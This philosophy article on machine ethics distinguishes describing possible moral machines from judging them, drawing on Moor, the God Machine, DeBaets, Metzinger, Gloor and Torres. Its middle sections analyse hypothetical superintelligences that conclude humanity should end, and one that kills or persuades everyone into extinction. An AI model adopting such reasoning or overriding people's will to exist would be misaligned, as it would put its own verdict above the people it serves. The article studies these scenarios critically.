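# Describing and Judging Possible Moral Machines: Speculative and Normative Work in Philosophy

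## Moral machines and two kinds of philosophical work about them

A moral machine, or artificial moral agent, is an artificial system that makes moral decisions or acts on moral reasons. Some authors count a program that applies a few rules about harm, while others require consciousness and free will. Machine ethics is the field of philosophy that studies such systems, and it includes two kinds of work. Some philosophers describe a machine that might exist one day and work out what would follow from its existence. Others argue that engineers ought to build such a machine, or that nobody should. A single article often does both, but the two are judged by different standards. A description of a possible machine can be good even if nobody ever builds it, whereas the value of advice to a government or laboratory depends much more on what the recipients are able to do.

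### What counts as a moral machine

The philosopher James Moor sorted ethical agents into four kinds in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006). He explained this influential classification again for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An ethical-impact agent is anything whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner arrive on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually concerning safety or security. One of Moor's examples is the cash machine, which has to dispense the right amount and checks that the funds are available. Its designers thought about honesty in advance, so the machine doesn't have to. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethical information in many kinds of situation, decide what to do, and find a reasonable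 resolution when principles conflict. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three ranked laws before they act. A full ethical agent also makes ethical judgements and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the power of a mind to have thoughts about things). Moor's example is a normal adult human being, and he gives no example of a machine in this category.

In these names, "ethical" means "related to ethics", not "morally good". Moor classes a computer that sends spam because of a virus as an implicit unethical agent. He also imagines a program with the millennium bug, which treats dates after 2000 as earlier than dates in the late twentieth century. The program does good until the end of 1999 and harm afterward, though its code stays the same.

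Moor is most interested in explicit agents, because they act from ethics rather than merely in line with it, as a cash machine does. He does not think that acting from ethics requires consciousness. A chess program can play well without any awareness of chess if it gets the right information and processes it properly, and he sees no reason why ethics should be different. He would judge a robot's competence on evidence, as people judge one another's, by comparing its decisions with human ones or asking it to justify them. He puts more trust in the justifications because humans disagree so much about ethics.

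Moor is much more guarded about full ethical agents. He calls the question of whether robots could ever become full ethical agents "a wonderful and speculative topic" and says robot ethics can proceed without an answer. He recommends explicit agents as the target because they are sophisticated enough to be worth the trouble and yet "not so sophisticated that they might never exist". He was therefore already choosing his subject partly by guessing what engineers could build, and in 2009 he placed even a sophisticated explicit agent in the future.

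Besides classifying, Moor suggests in his article that a robot might have distributed aid after Hurricane Katrina more competently and fairly than the human relief effort did, and he ends by claiming that ethical robots will make society better. A reader who thinks no machine should ever decide whom to rescue first can reject both claims and still use his four kinds.

### Describing a machine and judging it

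In speculative work, philosophers describe a possible moral machine and what would follow if it existed, without saying whether anyone should build it. In normative work, they reach a verdict, which is a conclusion that people should or should not build, use or permit some kind of moral machine.

Claims about Moor's relief robot can be of either kind. "A robot that ranked victims by their chance of survival would often leave the worst injured until last" is speculative. "No government should let a robot rank victims" is normative. "If engineers could make such a robot reliable, governments ought to use it" is also normative. It applies only if people can build a reliable robot, but it is still a judgement about what governments ought to do.

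The distinction between speculative and normative work on moral machines differs from the older one between descriptive and normative ethics. Descriptive ethics is the empirical study of what people believe about right and wrong. One example is the Moral Machine (the shared name is a coincidence), an online platform that asks the public about crash dilemmas for self-driving cars and collects the answers. The bioethicists Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, describe it as a merger of moral psychology, empirical bioethics and speculative bioethics. The answers are data about living people. A philosopher who describes a machine that does not exist has no such data, so readers have to check whether the description is consistent and whether the consequences follow. Normative ethics is also broader than normative work on moral machines,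 which judges the machines themselves. It includes arguments about lying, taxes and war, as well as arguments that use an imaginary machine to defend a moral claim about human freedom without judging whether anyone should build the machine.

A division within machine ethics looks even closer to the one between speculative and normative work. The meta-ethical part of the field is about what moral agency is, whether an artificial system could have it, and how such an agent would differ from a human one. The normative part covers a narrow and a wide set of questions. The narrow questions are about whether to design a machine to follow utilitarian principles, based on total benefit, or deontological ones, based on duties and prohibitions, or to reason case by case. The wide questions are about whether moral machines are a good thing at all and which decisions people should keep for themselves.

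Whether a piece of work is speculative or normative depends on its conclusion rather than its topic, so the distinction does not match the one between meta-ethics and the rest of the field. Asking whether an ordinary cash machine is an agent is meta-ethics, but it involves no speculation, because cash machines already exist. Working out how a strictly utilitarian care robot would treat a patient who refuses her medicine answers a question from the normative part of the field, but it only describes what the robot would do. The work becomes a judgment if it goes on to conclude that hospitals should not buy such a robot.

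### The God Machine and the surgeon's pill

The fullest short statement of the distinction comes from a blog post on new technology in general by Hannah Maslen, then Deputy Director of the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. In *Speculating about technology in ethics*, Maslen (2015) asks whether ethicists who speculate about future devices are just doing traditional thought experiments, like the brain in a vat. She answers that they only sometimes are, and that they ought to know when. She contrasts theoretical knowledge with practical recommendations, a distinction close to the one between speculative and normative work, though not quite identical.

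Her example of a pure thought experiment is the God Machine, which Savulescu and Persson (2012) introduced in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*. It is a computer that monitors the mental states of every human being. When it detects that someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes the person's mind or makes them forget the idea. This takes nanoseconds, and the person doesn't notice. The machine leaves petty theft and tax evasion alone, because interfering with freedom is itself bad and only preventing a greater evil could justify it. The question is whether people under such a machine are still free.

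Maslen calls this a strictly philosophical exercise. On her reading, nobody is proposing to develop the machine, which is meant to structure an analysis of freedom and its value. Persson and Savulescu, who invented the machine, largely agree. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they say that it is unlikely to become real in the foreseeable future, if ever, and that they want to find out whether anything could rationally justify most people's gut reaction against it. Harris, their long-standing opponent, also asks a conceptual question in *Moral Blindness* (2016), namely whether anything can properly count as moral enhancement if it denies people the possibility of choosing to try to be good.

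But the God Machine involves more judging than "strictly philosophical" suggests. In a passage quoted in the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, the 2012 article concedes that people under the machine may lose something, but argues that the absence of victims would outweigh the loss. By 2016 the machine's inventors were defending it against the charge that no one could regulate it. They imagined a democratically elected assembly that would review its operation. The machine would always prevent acts on one list and always allow acts on another, and it would stop the assembly from reclassifying either. This reads a good deal like institutional design, but Maslen is right that nobody recommends building the machine. The argument is best understood as a conditional verdict that, if such a machine existed, the harm it prevented would justify its limits on freedom.

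The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected both to the God Machine as imagined and to the way the thought experiment was used. In his 2013 reply, *Better Living Through Chemistry*, he borrows Philip Pettit's case of a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Sparrow argues that the God Machine has that sort of power over everyone, so it removes the freedom even of people who never think of murder. The 2012 article also maintains that recent science offers a realistic prospect of moral enhancement, and Sparrow replies that the God Machine can teach readers little about the ethics of more mundane technologies.

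Maslen makes the same complaint about a more ordinary example. Suppose, she writes, that a pill is completely safe and cures fatigue. Should a surgeon have to take it, and may patients then expect more of her? Thinking about this "Cognitive Enhancer X" can help us understand the scope of professional duties and what one person owes to another in her care, but the Royal College of Surgeons cannot use it to decide what to put in its guidance today. A real wakefulness drug such as modafinil has side effects and works differently in different people. It may improve one mental capacity while impairing another, and whoever takes it still has to make up the sleep. All of this bears on whether surgeons should be required to take the drug, but the example leaves it out by assuming that the pill is completely safe. Her central claim is therefore that idealised technologies yield theoretical knowledge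 but no practical recommendations.

The longer version of the post, the Uehiro Centre's *Speculating about technology in ethics*, turns this into four recommendations. Authors should decide whether they are after conceptual analysis, concrete advice or both, and say so. For conceptual analysis, they should isolate the factor that interests them and vary it carefully; guesses about what a real device would be like may do harm here. For concrete advice, they should take account of every known detail of the technology, and qualify the advice more the less is known. Finally, they should not draw policy conclusions directly from a hypothetical case. Maslen also warns against the reverse mistake of concluding from the defects of modafinil that nothing like Cognitive Enhancer X will ever exist.

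Her central claim is a little too strong without the word "alone", which she uses elsewhere in the post. Idealisation removes defects, so we learn little about the flawed version of a machine by approving of the ideal one, but an objection to the ideal version can also apply to the flawed one. If Sparrow is right that a God Machine in perfect working order would dominate its subjects, then a flawed machine with the same power over minds would dominate them too. This inference still needs the factual premise that the real device would have such power, which no thought experiment can establish.

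### Other meanings of "speculative"

Johnson and Romanis draw a different distinction, between speculative bioethics and translational bioethics, which tries to bring academic reflection into policy and practice. Universities and funders increasingly want translational work, and Johnson and Romanis aim to defend speculation against that pressure. They say the two categories can overlap and don't cover the whole field.

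According to Johnson and Romanis, speculation can serve as a tool in two ways. It can clarify a present problem. For instance, writers who imagine artificial placentas in today's hospitals show how dangerous it already is to treat a pregnant woman and her fetus as opponents, since the device would give doctors another means of coercing her. Or it can prepare for later work. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give anyone whatever experiences they desired while they floated in a tank, and asked whether one should plug in for life. Johnson and Romanis see this as an early version of current questions about time online. But speculation can also be the content of the work, with no practical benefit in view, as when someone asks whether humanity ought to embrace a posthuman future.

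Johnson and Romanis count a speculative inquiry as bioethics only if it includes a practical "ought" question. They would assign the question "would a posthuman future be a good thing?" to theoretical ethics. Much of what they call speculative bioethics therefore consists of verdicts on future technology, which makes it normative work. Maslen separates two products and warns against presenting one as the other. Johnson and Romanis are more interested in how the imaginary case can help with the practical one. Both views can be true, since an imaginary case may raise a good question without being enough to answer it.

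Johnson and Romanis take a similar view to hers on method. They think writers should say that their work is speculative, what it speculates about and why, especially because writers under pressure to publish are tempted to present remote technology as urgent. Writers should also beware of technological determinism, the assumption that a technology is coming whatever anyone decides. A writer who goes straight to the problems people will face once the device exists has skipped the question of whether to develop it. Writers should also acknowledge the values built into the way they frame a problem. Some philosophers present the artificial placenta as a compromise over abortion, because a pregnancy could end without the death of the fetus. That framing assumes that abortion is a problem in need of a solution, and Johnson and Romanis say that most of the writers who use it neither acknowledge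 nor defend this assumption.

Another use of "speculative" causes the most confusion. Critics such as the philosopher Alfred Nordmann use "speculative ethics" as a reproach for moral verdicts on technology that may never exist. They are criticizing a kind of normative work, and need not object to someone who only describes an improbable machine. Readers of this literature therefore need to check whether "speculative" refers to a description without a verdict, any inquiry about the future, or a verdict on something unlikely.

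### Three kinds of possibility

Like "speculative", "possible" has more than one meaning. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if it is also compatible with the laws of nature, and technically possible if people could also build it with means they have or can foresee. Whatever is technically possible is therefore physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible, but the converses are false.

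A robot cannot logically both obey every order and never harm anyone if its owner orders it to harm someone. Asimov's laws avoid this contradiction by ranking the duty not to injure human beings above the duty to obey.

The God Machine seems logically possible, but one version of it would be physically impossible. If it were a single computer in a single building, it could not change the mind of a would-be murderer in another city within nanoseconds, because light travels only about thirty centimetres in a nanosecond. A version with a device in every skull would avoid this problem, though it might face others. The machine's logical possibility is also less certain than it seems. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* questions whether the machine is intelligible at all, given established views of how beliefs, desires and intentions fit together. If an intention grows out of what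 a person believes and wants, it is hard to say what it would mean to replace the intention and leave the rest of the mind unchanged.

As far as anyone knows, an artificial system that fully reproduced the workings of a human brain is physically possible. Brains are physical things, and Johnson and Romanis see nothing that rules out an exact replica in theory. But nobody knows how to build one, and a working replica would not settle whether it was a full ethical agent in Moor's sense, because philosophers dispute whether a copy of the brain's workings would be conscious. A much simpler machine is enough to illustrate technical possibility. Researchers have tried to give a prototype robot vacuum cleaner an ethics module that takes animals' lives into account, so that it can avoid sucking up a ladybird in its path.

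How feasible an imagined technology must be depends on the purpose of the argument. An analysis of freedom requires only a consistent description of the machine, while advice on surgical practice requires a drug that exists or soon will. A reader who commented on Maslen's post at the Uehiro Centre proposed a threshold between the two. He argued that people could talk productively about atom bombs in 1939 because physicists already knew about uranium fission and the remaining work was basically engineering, but that philosophers should draw no practical conclusions when the science itself is missing. By that test, they could not judge whether to build the God Machine until brain science could recognise anyone's intention to commit murder as it forms and distinguish it from merely imagining a murder, as a crime novelist might.

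## How to describe a possible moral machine without judging it

To describe a possible moral machine well, a philosopher needs a method for separating invented details about the machine from facts about the world and from their own values. Without one, readers cannot tell which of these supports the conclusion.

Suppose someone asks whether a hospital machine that never lies could keep a diagnosis secret from a patient. The writer should state this question first, because it determines which features of the machine matter. The writer should then stipulate the machine's capacities. This one knows every patient's diagnosis and never asserts anything it believes to be false. The description can leave out its size and power supply, which don't affect the answer.

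The writer then labels every premise. A stipulated premise, such as "the machine never lies", is true of the imaginary case because the writer made it so. A conceptual premise is true because of what the words mean, such as "declining to answer is not lying". An empirical premise is about the actual world and could turn out to be false, such as "patients talk to each other and soon learn how the machine behaves". An evaluative premise is a claim that something is good or bad, or that someone ought to do something. "Doctors should never hide a diagnosis from a patient" is evaluative, and the writer can answer the question without it.

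After labelling the premises, the writer varies one feature at a time, much as Maslen advises. If the machine answers every question truthfully, any patient who asks will learn the diagnosis. If it declines to answer only when the patient is seriously ill, anyone who knows the policy can infer the diagnosis from its silence. If it answers no one, nobody can infer anything from its silence. A writer who changed two features at once, perhaps by also letting the machine lie, could not tell which change had made the difference.

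The exercise shows that, of these three machines, only the one that refuses everybody can keep the secret. To decide whether a hospital should install it, the writer would also need premises about honesty and patients' rights.

Philosophers can follow this procedure whether they analyse what a moral machine would need, tell a story about one, or report what rival theories imply about such a story. These three kinds of description support different conclusions. Each author discussed below provides a good example of one kind but also goes beyond description at some point.

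### Conditions for moral agency

DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, works out what a robot would need to be a moral agent. She defines an agent as a place where decisions and actions originate, such as a brain or a processing centre, and calls it "moral" if it is oriented toward the good, and not merely by accident. An agent that fails to do good can therefore be immoral and still count as a moral agent, while something with no such orientation is amoral.

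DeBaets then argues for four conditions. The agent needs embodiment, meaning that its decisions have real effects in the physical world, though its body need not look human and its decision centre may be far from where it acts. It must also be able to learn, which involves changing how it makes decisions as well as storing information. In a simple case, a robot gets better at following the rules it was given, while in an advanced case it revises the rules themselves, which she compares to the beginnings of virtue. The agent also needs empathy, which requires at least a basic recognition that others have their own thoughts and needs. For example, a robot that rushes in to help must be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack. Finally, the agent needs a teleology, or built-in direction, toward the good, which requires both that its makers design it to be moral and that it want to be moral.

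DeBaets also argues that a moral agent does not need great processing power, complete freedom, humanlike consciousness, an immaterial soul or a sense of God. Some rule-following is probably necessary, but a machine that breaks down whenever its rules conflict does not qualify. Moor reserved his highest category for agents with consciousness and free will. DeBaets thinks a machine could be a moral agent "in a very real sense" even while the problem of consciousness remained unsolved.

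This kind of analysis yields conditional statements, such as "if a machine cannot recognise that others have needs, it is not a moral agent". A critic can refute them with a counterexample, without knowing any engineering. For example, a person who feels almost nothing for others but helps them out of duty seems to be a moral agent. If he is, moral agency does not require fellow feeling. DeBaets could answer that he still recognises other people's needs, which is most of what she means by empathy. That answer does less to defend her stronger claim that machine morality requires emotion.

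The embodiment condition is also open to question. A program that rejects loan applications has no robot body, but it can ruin someone. DeBaets might count it as embodied, since she allows an agent to act at a distance, but then the condition would exclude very little.

After setting out her conditions, DeBaets asks whether machines could meet them and answers "Probably". She thinks robots already had rudimentary forms of all four features in 2014, so engineers needed to extend and combine them rather than make a qualitative leap. One of her examples is Kismet, a sociable robot built by Cynthia Breazeal, which cowered when someone shouted at it and responded gently to a gentle voice. But cowering at a loud noise does not show that Kismet recognised anyone's needs. DeBaets acknowledges that people readily pity cuddly robots whatever is going on inside them, and that no existing machine came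 close to combining all four features. Her "Probably" is an empirical forecast, and her analysis of moral agency does not support it, however good that analysis is.

She also makes a small, tentative judgement about design. She suggests that a machine that could rewrite its own goals might not be entirely desirable, because it could cease to be a moral agent and become dangerous. The point that it would no longer meet her conditions is conceptual, but the suggestion that engineers should perhaps avoid such a design is a judgement.

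### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

*Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (Metzinger, 2017) describes a possible moral machine through a scenario. The anti-natalism in the title is the view that coming into existence has negative value, and its supporters typically conclude that people should stop having children. Metzinger asks readers to imagine a superintelligence, an artificial system that surpasses human beings in every field, including moral reasoning, and that they accept as an authority. It is benevolent and fully respects their interests and the values they gave it.

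The superintelligence studies all the evidence about life on Earth. It concludes that conscious creatures suffer much more than they can discover for themselves, that bad experience almost always outweighs good in their lives, and that people implicitly value preventing suffering above promoting happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it decides that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet. Human beings are too attached to existence to see this. The story ends when the superintelligence "decides to act benevolently".

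Metzinger himself calls one of his premises empirical. The table extends the labelling to the whole argument.

| Step in the scenario | Label |
|---|---|
| A superintelligence exists, reasons about morality better than people do, and has their trust | Stipulated |
| It respects human interests and the values its makers gave it | Stipulated |
| One of humanity's highest values is the happiness of all sentient beings | Empirical, since it concerns what people value |
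| Conscious creatures suffer far more than they can discover, and their lives almost never reach a neutral balance | Mainly empirical, but any "balance" requires a way of weighing pain against joy |
| Evolution has made creatures deceive themselves about this | Empirical |
| Suffering feels more urgent than joy and is not its mirror image | Empirical |
| Minimising suffering is a higher value than maximising happiness | Evaluative |
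| Nobody can suffer from their own non-existence | Conceptual |
| Non-existence is in the best interest of future self-conscious beings | Evaluative conclusion |

Labeling the premises makes it easier to see how much each contributes. If nearly all lives contain more bad than good, a machine that gave joy and suffering equal weight would already have a reason to prevent future lives, and the argument would not need to give suffering special importance. If most lives are good on balance, the argument depends on how much priority suffering has. If preventing any suffering, however slight, matters more than any amount of joy, the machine can still reach its conclusion. If suffering counts only somewhat more than joy, the result depends on how much of each there is. Metzinger asks whether the priority would be absolute or relative and leaves the question open.

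The conceptual premise that nobody can suffer from not existing implies that non-existence is painless, but not that it is better than a happy life. To reach that further conclusion, the machine must also hold that missed joys do not matter or that suffering outweighs them, and it must explain how beings who never exist could have interests.

Metzinger's machine also needs a further premise to get from facts about suffering to a ranking of values. He writes that it "logically concludes" that minimising suffering is the higher value, but its evidence is that suffering feels urgent and that people think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier. These are facts about feelings and opinions. Metzinger partly supplies the missing premise when he explains that the machine has no access to moral facts, because in his view there are none. It takes people's moral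 intuitions as given and looks for the best way to make them consistent.

Metzinger varies one premise himself. He says his claim about the prevalence of suffering "might be false", or that people might be able to make it false with meditation, new drugs or future neurotechnology. In his Scenario 2, the superintelligence helps people alter their own brains so that their lives become good overall or they get beyond the opposition between pleasure and pain. The machine then loses its main reason for wanting humanity to die out. Wild animals would still suffer even if all 7.3 billion people became "vegan Buddhas", so the change does not undermine the machine's conclusion about other conscious creatures.

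He concludes only that it is logically possible for a superior computational system to arrive at anti-natalism for purely ethical reasons. He assigns the scenario no probability and makes no claim about whether or when it will come true.

A single consistent scenario is enough to show that a machine could understand ethics better than people do, wish them well, and still want humanity to end, which many people might assume is impossible. The scenario provides no evidence that such a machine is likely. A critic who wants to reject it has to find a contradiction in it, because an engineering problem would not show that the machine is impossible in principle.

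Metzinger also makes claims about actual people in his own voice, outside the story. He claims that the deepest human cognitive bias is "existence bias", a readiness to do almost anything to go on existing, even when this is irrational. He relates it to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's proposal that people predict their own future existence and then act to confirm the prediction, and to the craving for existence described by the Buddha. He also says it is easy to predict that humanity would immediately declare war on an anti-natalist superintelligence. This is an empirical claim, and he gives no evidence for it beyond the supposed bias.

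Other claims in the essay are judgments. Metzinger repeats his long-standing call for a moratorium on artificial consciousness, and he says that government agencies should fund research into whether a self-conscious AI could be free of suffering. Neither recommendation follows from the scenario, in which he does not specify that the superintelligence is conscious. A reader can accept or reject the moratorium whether or not they find the machine conceivable.

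### Gloor's reply

Lukas Gloor makes the most useful criticism of the scenario in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, written for the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation concerned with reducing suffering. He finds merit in the idea of existence bias and sees many reasons for giving suffering priority, but he argues that the set-up is underdetermined and therefore begs the question. There is probably no single correct way to teach a machine to do ethics. Its makers would first have to decide what they meant by "ethics" or "altruism", and the machine's conclusions would depend on that decision.

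Training the machine on examples would not avoid the problem, because someone has to choose and label the examples. The makers would also have to tell it what to infer from them. If it looked for revealed preferences, the ones people show in their choices, it could never conclude that human beings are biased in favour of existence, since it would treat their determination to stay alive as just another preference. It might instead look for what people would want if they were better informed, more principled and less hypocritical. It could then find a bias, but human values conflict, and the conflicts can be resolved in many ways. One consistent set of values might keep the intuition about the urgency of suffering and drop the attachment to existence, and another might do the reverse.

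Gloor concludes that the scenario is logically conceivable only if the makers' original recipe allowed the machine to adopt a view that most people vehemently reject. He thinks people might accept such a recipe if the machine could eventually persuade them, by argument without trickery, that it understood their values better than they did. If it could not, they would have to choose whether to trust the recipe or their own convictions. He thinks the question behind the thought experiment is whether people would allow a machine to classify their preference for continued existence as a bias, or would rule this out from the start.

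This does not refute Metzinger's modest conclusion that the machine is conceivable. He needs only one way to produce it, and Gloor does not deny that there is one. But Gloor shows that the set-up is missing a premise about how the machine gets from human intuitions to moral conclusions. Calling the machine "benevolent" and "an authority" does not specify the method, and different methods lead to different results. Writers can fix this by stipulating the method and then varying it. A fuller version would say that the machine extrapolates human values, treats the urgency of suffering as fixed, and may revise everything else.

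Gloor also objects that the superintelligence counts only good and bad experiences. He thinks this leaves out people's life goals and the things that give their lives meaning, which he considers very important. A machine that also counted these might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence about suffering.

In the second half of his reply, Gloor argues that people should want a cooperative approach to AI that has the broadest possible support, leads to comparatively little suffering and includes safeguards against catastrophic failure. He says the requirement of broad support most probably rules out universal anti-natalism, but Scenario 2 could satisfy it. Gloor puts this normative part under its own heading, so readers can easily separate it from his analysis.

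### Extinction according to three theories

A writer can also describe a possible machine by reporting what different moral theories imply about it. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, imagines a superintelligence that invents a physics beyond human understanding. Within a week everyone on Earth is dead, and the machine uses the atoms in their bodies for its own purposes. Torres does not endorse this scenario and is sceptical of the arguments behind it, but asks whether such an event would be bad, and why, supposing that it could happen.

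Torres distinguishes between going extinct and being extinct, much as other philosophers distinguish dying from being dead. Nearly everyone agrees that the process of going extinct would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. On equivalence views, nothing else about extinction can be bad. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity afterward is also bad, because there would be no more happy lives, science, art or memory of the dead. Derek Parfit thought the difference between 99 per cent of humanity dying and everyone dying was much greater than the difference between peace and 99 per cent dying. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them still condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

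Torres then keeps the outcome the same but varies how it happens. In one version the superintelligence attacks people with drones or engineered diseases. All three groups consider this terrible, but for different reasons, and most pro-extinctionists would add that the world would be better once the killing was over. In another version everyone dies instantly and painlessly. Equivalence theorists may disagree with one another about this, depending on whether they think, like Epicurus, that death cannot harm the person who dies.

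In the most revealing version, the machine persuades everyone to stop having children and humanity dies out over 120 years. It uses an argument from the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad if nobody exists to be deprived of it. Metzinger's superintelligence would need a premise like this to conclude that non-existence is better and not just painless, and Torres notes a resemblance between the two scenarios. If the machine used good arguments and no coercion, equivalence theorists would presumably have no objection to the extinction, and most pro-extinctionists would consider it very good. Further-loss theorists would still consider it very bad, and the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

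A report like this can show where theories diverge and which facts the disagreement depends on. All three groups condemn the drones, so someone who asked them only about that case might think they agree. A critic can check the report against what each theory's supporters have written. But even an accurate report cannot show which theory is correct.

The results can also depend on the definition of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originated on Earth. By that definition, a superintelligence made here would belong to humanity, so if it killed all of us and survived, humanity would not be extinct. Torres avoids this complication by considering only machines that have no moral value of their own.

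Torres openly holds a qualified equivalence view and supports measures to prevent catastrophes. That support is a verdict, but readers can recognize it as Torres's own and set it aside.

### Can anyone describe a moral machine neutrally?

The word "benevolent" seems to make it hard to describe a moral machine without judging it. In Metzinger's scenario the word is supposed to describe a machine, but calling a machine benevolent also praises it. Philosophers call such concepts thick, a term Bernard Williams introduced in 1985, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. Calling someone cruel or generous both describes and evaluates what they do. Thin concepts, such as "good" and "ought", evaluate with little or no description. A critic could say that nobody can describe a moral machine without using thick concepts, so every such description is already a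 judgement.

A writer could try to describe a machine without judging it by using a word like "benevolent" without its praise. R. M. Hare thought this kind of separation was possible, at least in principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, he suggested that a speaker could put a word like "rude" in quotation marks, or say it in a certain tone of voice, to pick out the behaviour without condemning it. John McDowell argued that description and evaluation are harder to separate. An outsider who has no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" could not predict which new cases insiders would call chaste, even after seeing many examples, because only someone who understands the evaluation can see what the cases have in common. If "benevolent" works the same way, no neutral list of capacities will pick out all and only the benevolent machines.

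Adding "if" or "might" does not remove the evaluation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who object to the values behind "chaste" are reluctant not only to call someone chaste, but also to deny it, to ask about it, or to say that someone might be chaste. The evaluation persists in all these sentences. By the same reasoning, someone who says that there might one day be a benevolent machine is already speaking well of it. This matters for speculative work, which consists largely of such sentences.

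Philosophers of science face a similar problem. In the 3:16 interview *On the Science of Wellbeing*, Anna Alexandrova calls neutrality "hopeless" for the social, environmental and medical sciences, because concepts such as health and peace depend heavily on value judgements. She calls empirical generalisations whose terms depend on such judgements "mixed claims". One of Peters's (2020) examples is the claim that unemployment reduces well-being. To support it, researchers need both data and a view about what it is for a life to go well. Peters thinks mixed claims are seriously risky because they can look like conclusions from evidence alone. Metzinger's claim that lives almost never have a positive balance is also a mixed claim.

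The best reply is to admit that these words evaluate and to specify what they evaluate. Calling a machine "benevolent" expresses approval of its motives but leaves open whether anyone should build it. For example, the superintelligence in Metzinger's own scenario has kind intentions, yet he expects humanity to go to war with it.

This reply does not depend on Hare being right. Williams, who accepted McDowell's argument, thought that an anthropologist could follow a community's use of a thick concept by imaginatively grasping its evaluative point, without sharing the evaluation. A philosopher can likewise work out what a benevolent machine would do without approving of it. Writers can make this explicit by introducing a description with "whether or not this is a good thing", although philosophers disagree about how far such phrases suspend the evaluation. Flatly denying the evaluation works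 less well, since most people find it odd to hear that someone is chaste but not good in any way for it.

Mixed claims take a little more work. The abstract *Values in Science* (2023) asks whether researchers lose anything by restating such claims as conditionals. For Metzinger's purposes, they would lose nothing. People could in principle test the claim "If an hour of pain counts twice as much as an hour of joy, most lives have a negative balance" without accepting the weighting. Metzinger doesn't need to defend any particular weighting because his conclusion concerns only what is conceivable, but someone using the same premise to advise a government would.

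Someone who writes a long essay about a machine that recommends extinction presumably thinks the subject matters, so a critic might also say that choosing a topic already expresses a value. That value concerns the importance of the inquiry, and people who dread such a machine could share it with people who welcome it. Alexandrova makes the point better in The Brains Blog's *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, where she argues that even researchers who look only for generalisations have to make value-laden choices, such as which of people's evaluations of their lives to count. Metzinger makes a similar choice when he has his superintelligence count experiences and ignore life goals. Writers can't avoid all such choices, but they can state them as premises and vary them.

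### How to find a hidden verdict

A hidden verdict is a judgement that a writer conveys through wording, premises or choice of cases while claiming only to describe. The simplest way to look for one is to replace each evaluative word with the capacity or behaviour it stands for and check whether the argument still works.

The sentence "A benevolent care robot would protect patients from their own bad decisions" can be reworded to remove its judgments. If "benevolent" means designed to keep patients alive, and the robot protects them by overriding any refusal of treatment that it expects to be fatal, the sentence becomes "A care robot designed to keep patients alive would override refusals of treatment that it expected to be fatal." Supporters and opponents of the robot can both accept this version, whereas opponents could accept the original only by conceding that the refusals were bad decisions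 and that overriding them protected the patients. McDowell's argument does not rule out this rewording, because the replacement only has to fit this robot, not everything that anyone would call benevolent.

A second check is to put "whether or not this is a good thing" in front of each sentence. The revised sentence still reads naturally, but the original sounds strange, because a robot that protects people from bad decisions is presumably doing something good.

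Metzinger's scenario is harder to describe neutrally. He writes that existence bias makes biological creatures "unable to realize this fact", namely that non-existence is in their best interest. "Bias" implies an error of judgement. The German version of the essay (Metzinger 2017) uses a more neutral word, *Überlebenstrieb*, or survival drive, but the creatures still "suffer from" it and still fail to recognise a fact. People can only realise or recognise what is true, so these verbs commit the writer to the superintelligence's conclusion even without the word "bias". A neutral version would be "Biological creatures reject this conclusion because they have a strong drive to survive", which leaves open whether they are right to reject it.

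It also helps to ask whose judgement a word expresses. Toward the end of his essay, Metzinger imagines the superintelligence telling people that it is time to end the "ugly biological bootstrap-phase" on Earth. "Ugly" could be the machine's view, and so part of the story, or Metzinger's own judgement. He could have prevented the ambiguity by attributing the word to one of them.

Some descriptive sentences sound like verdicts. One of DeBaets's conditions can be fairly summarised as "A machine without empathy is not a moral agent", which may seem to condemn the machine. If we replace "empathy" and "moral agent", the sentence becomes "A machine that cannot recognise that others have thoughts and needs does not satisfy the definition", which keeps everything she needs. She allows that moral agents can be immoral, so we can deny that a machine is a moral agent without blaming it for anything.

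Hare thought a writer could make an evaluative word neutral by putting it in quotation marks, but in a report of other people's theories the marks can also signal disbelief. Torres, for example, puts "utopian" and "superior" in quotation marks when describing the future that transhumanists hope for, and calls its digital inhabitants "supposedly happy". Transhumanists, who want to use technology to transform human beings, would hardly describe their hopes that way. A fair report would name the features they value, such as much longer lives and greater intelligence, and let readers decide whether these would make a utopia.

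None of these checks will detect a verdict that depends on which facts the writer includes. For example, a relief robot that ranked victims by their chance of survival would often leave the worst injured until last. This earlier claim contains no obvious word of praise or blame, but an article that reported only such consequences would amount to a case against the robot. A writer can check for this by looking for other consequences of the same stipulation. If the robot's estimates are accurate and rescuers are scarce, the ranking might also save more lives, and a writer who mentions the first consequence should mention the second.

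## How to find out whether the machine could be built

A philosopher can describe a moral machine consistently, label every premise and remove every hidden verdict without learning whether anyone could build it. Anyone who wants to give advice about the machine also needs to know whether it is technically feasible, meaning whether people could build it within a stated time and budget.

Writers can save work by making three checks in order. They should first look for a proof that the machine is impossible, because a sound proof makes further inquiry pointless. If they find none, they should look at what existing systems can do. Forecasts come last because they are the weakest evidence and are hard to judge without knowing what engineers have already built.

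### From imagining a machine to building one

David Hume held that nothing we can clearly imagine is absolutely impossible. If he was right, a writer who can clearly imagine a machine already knows that it is logically possible.

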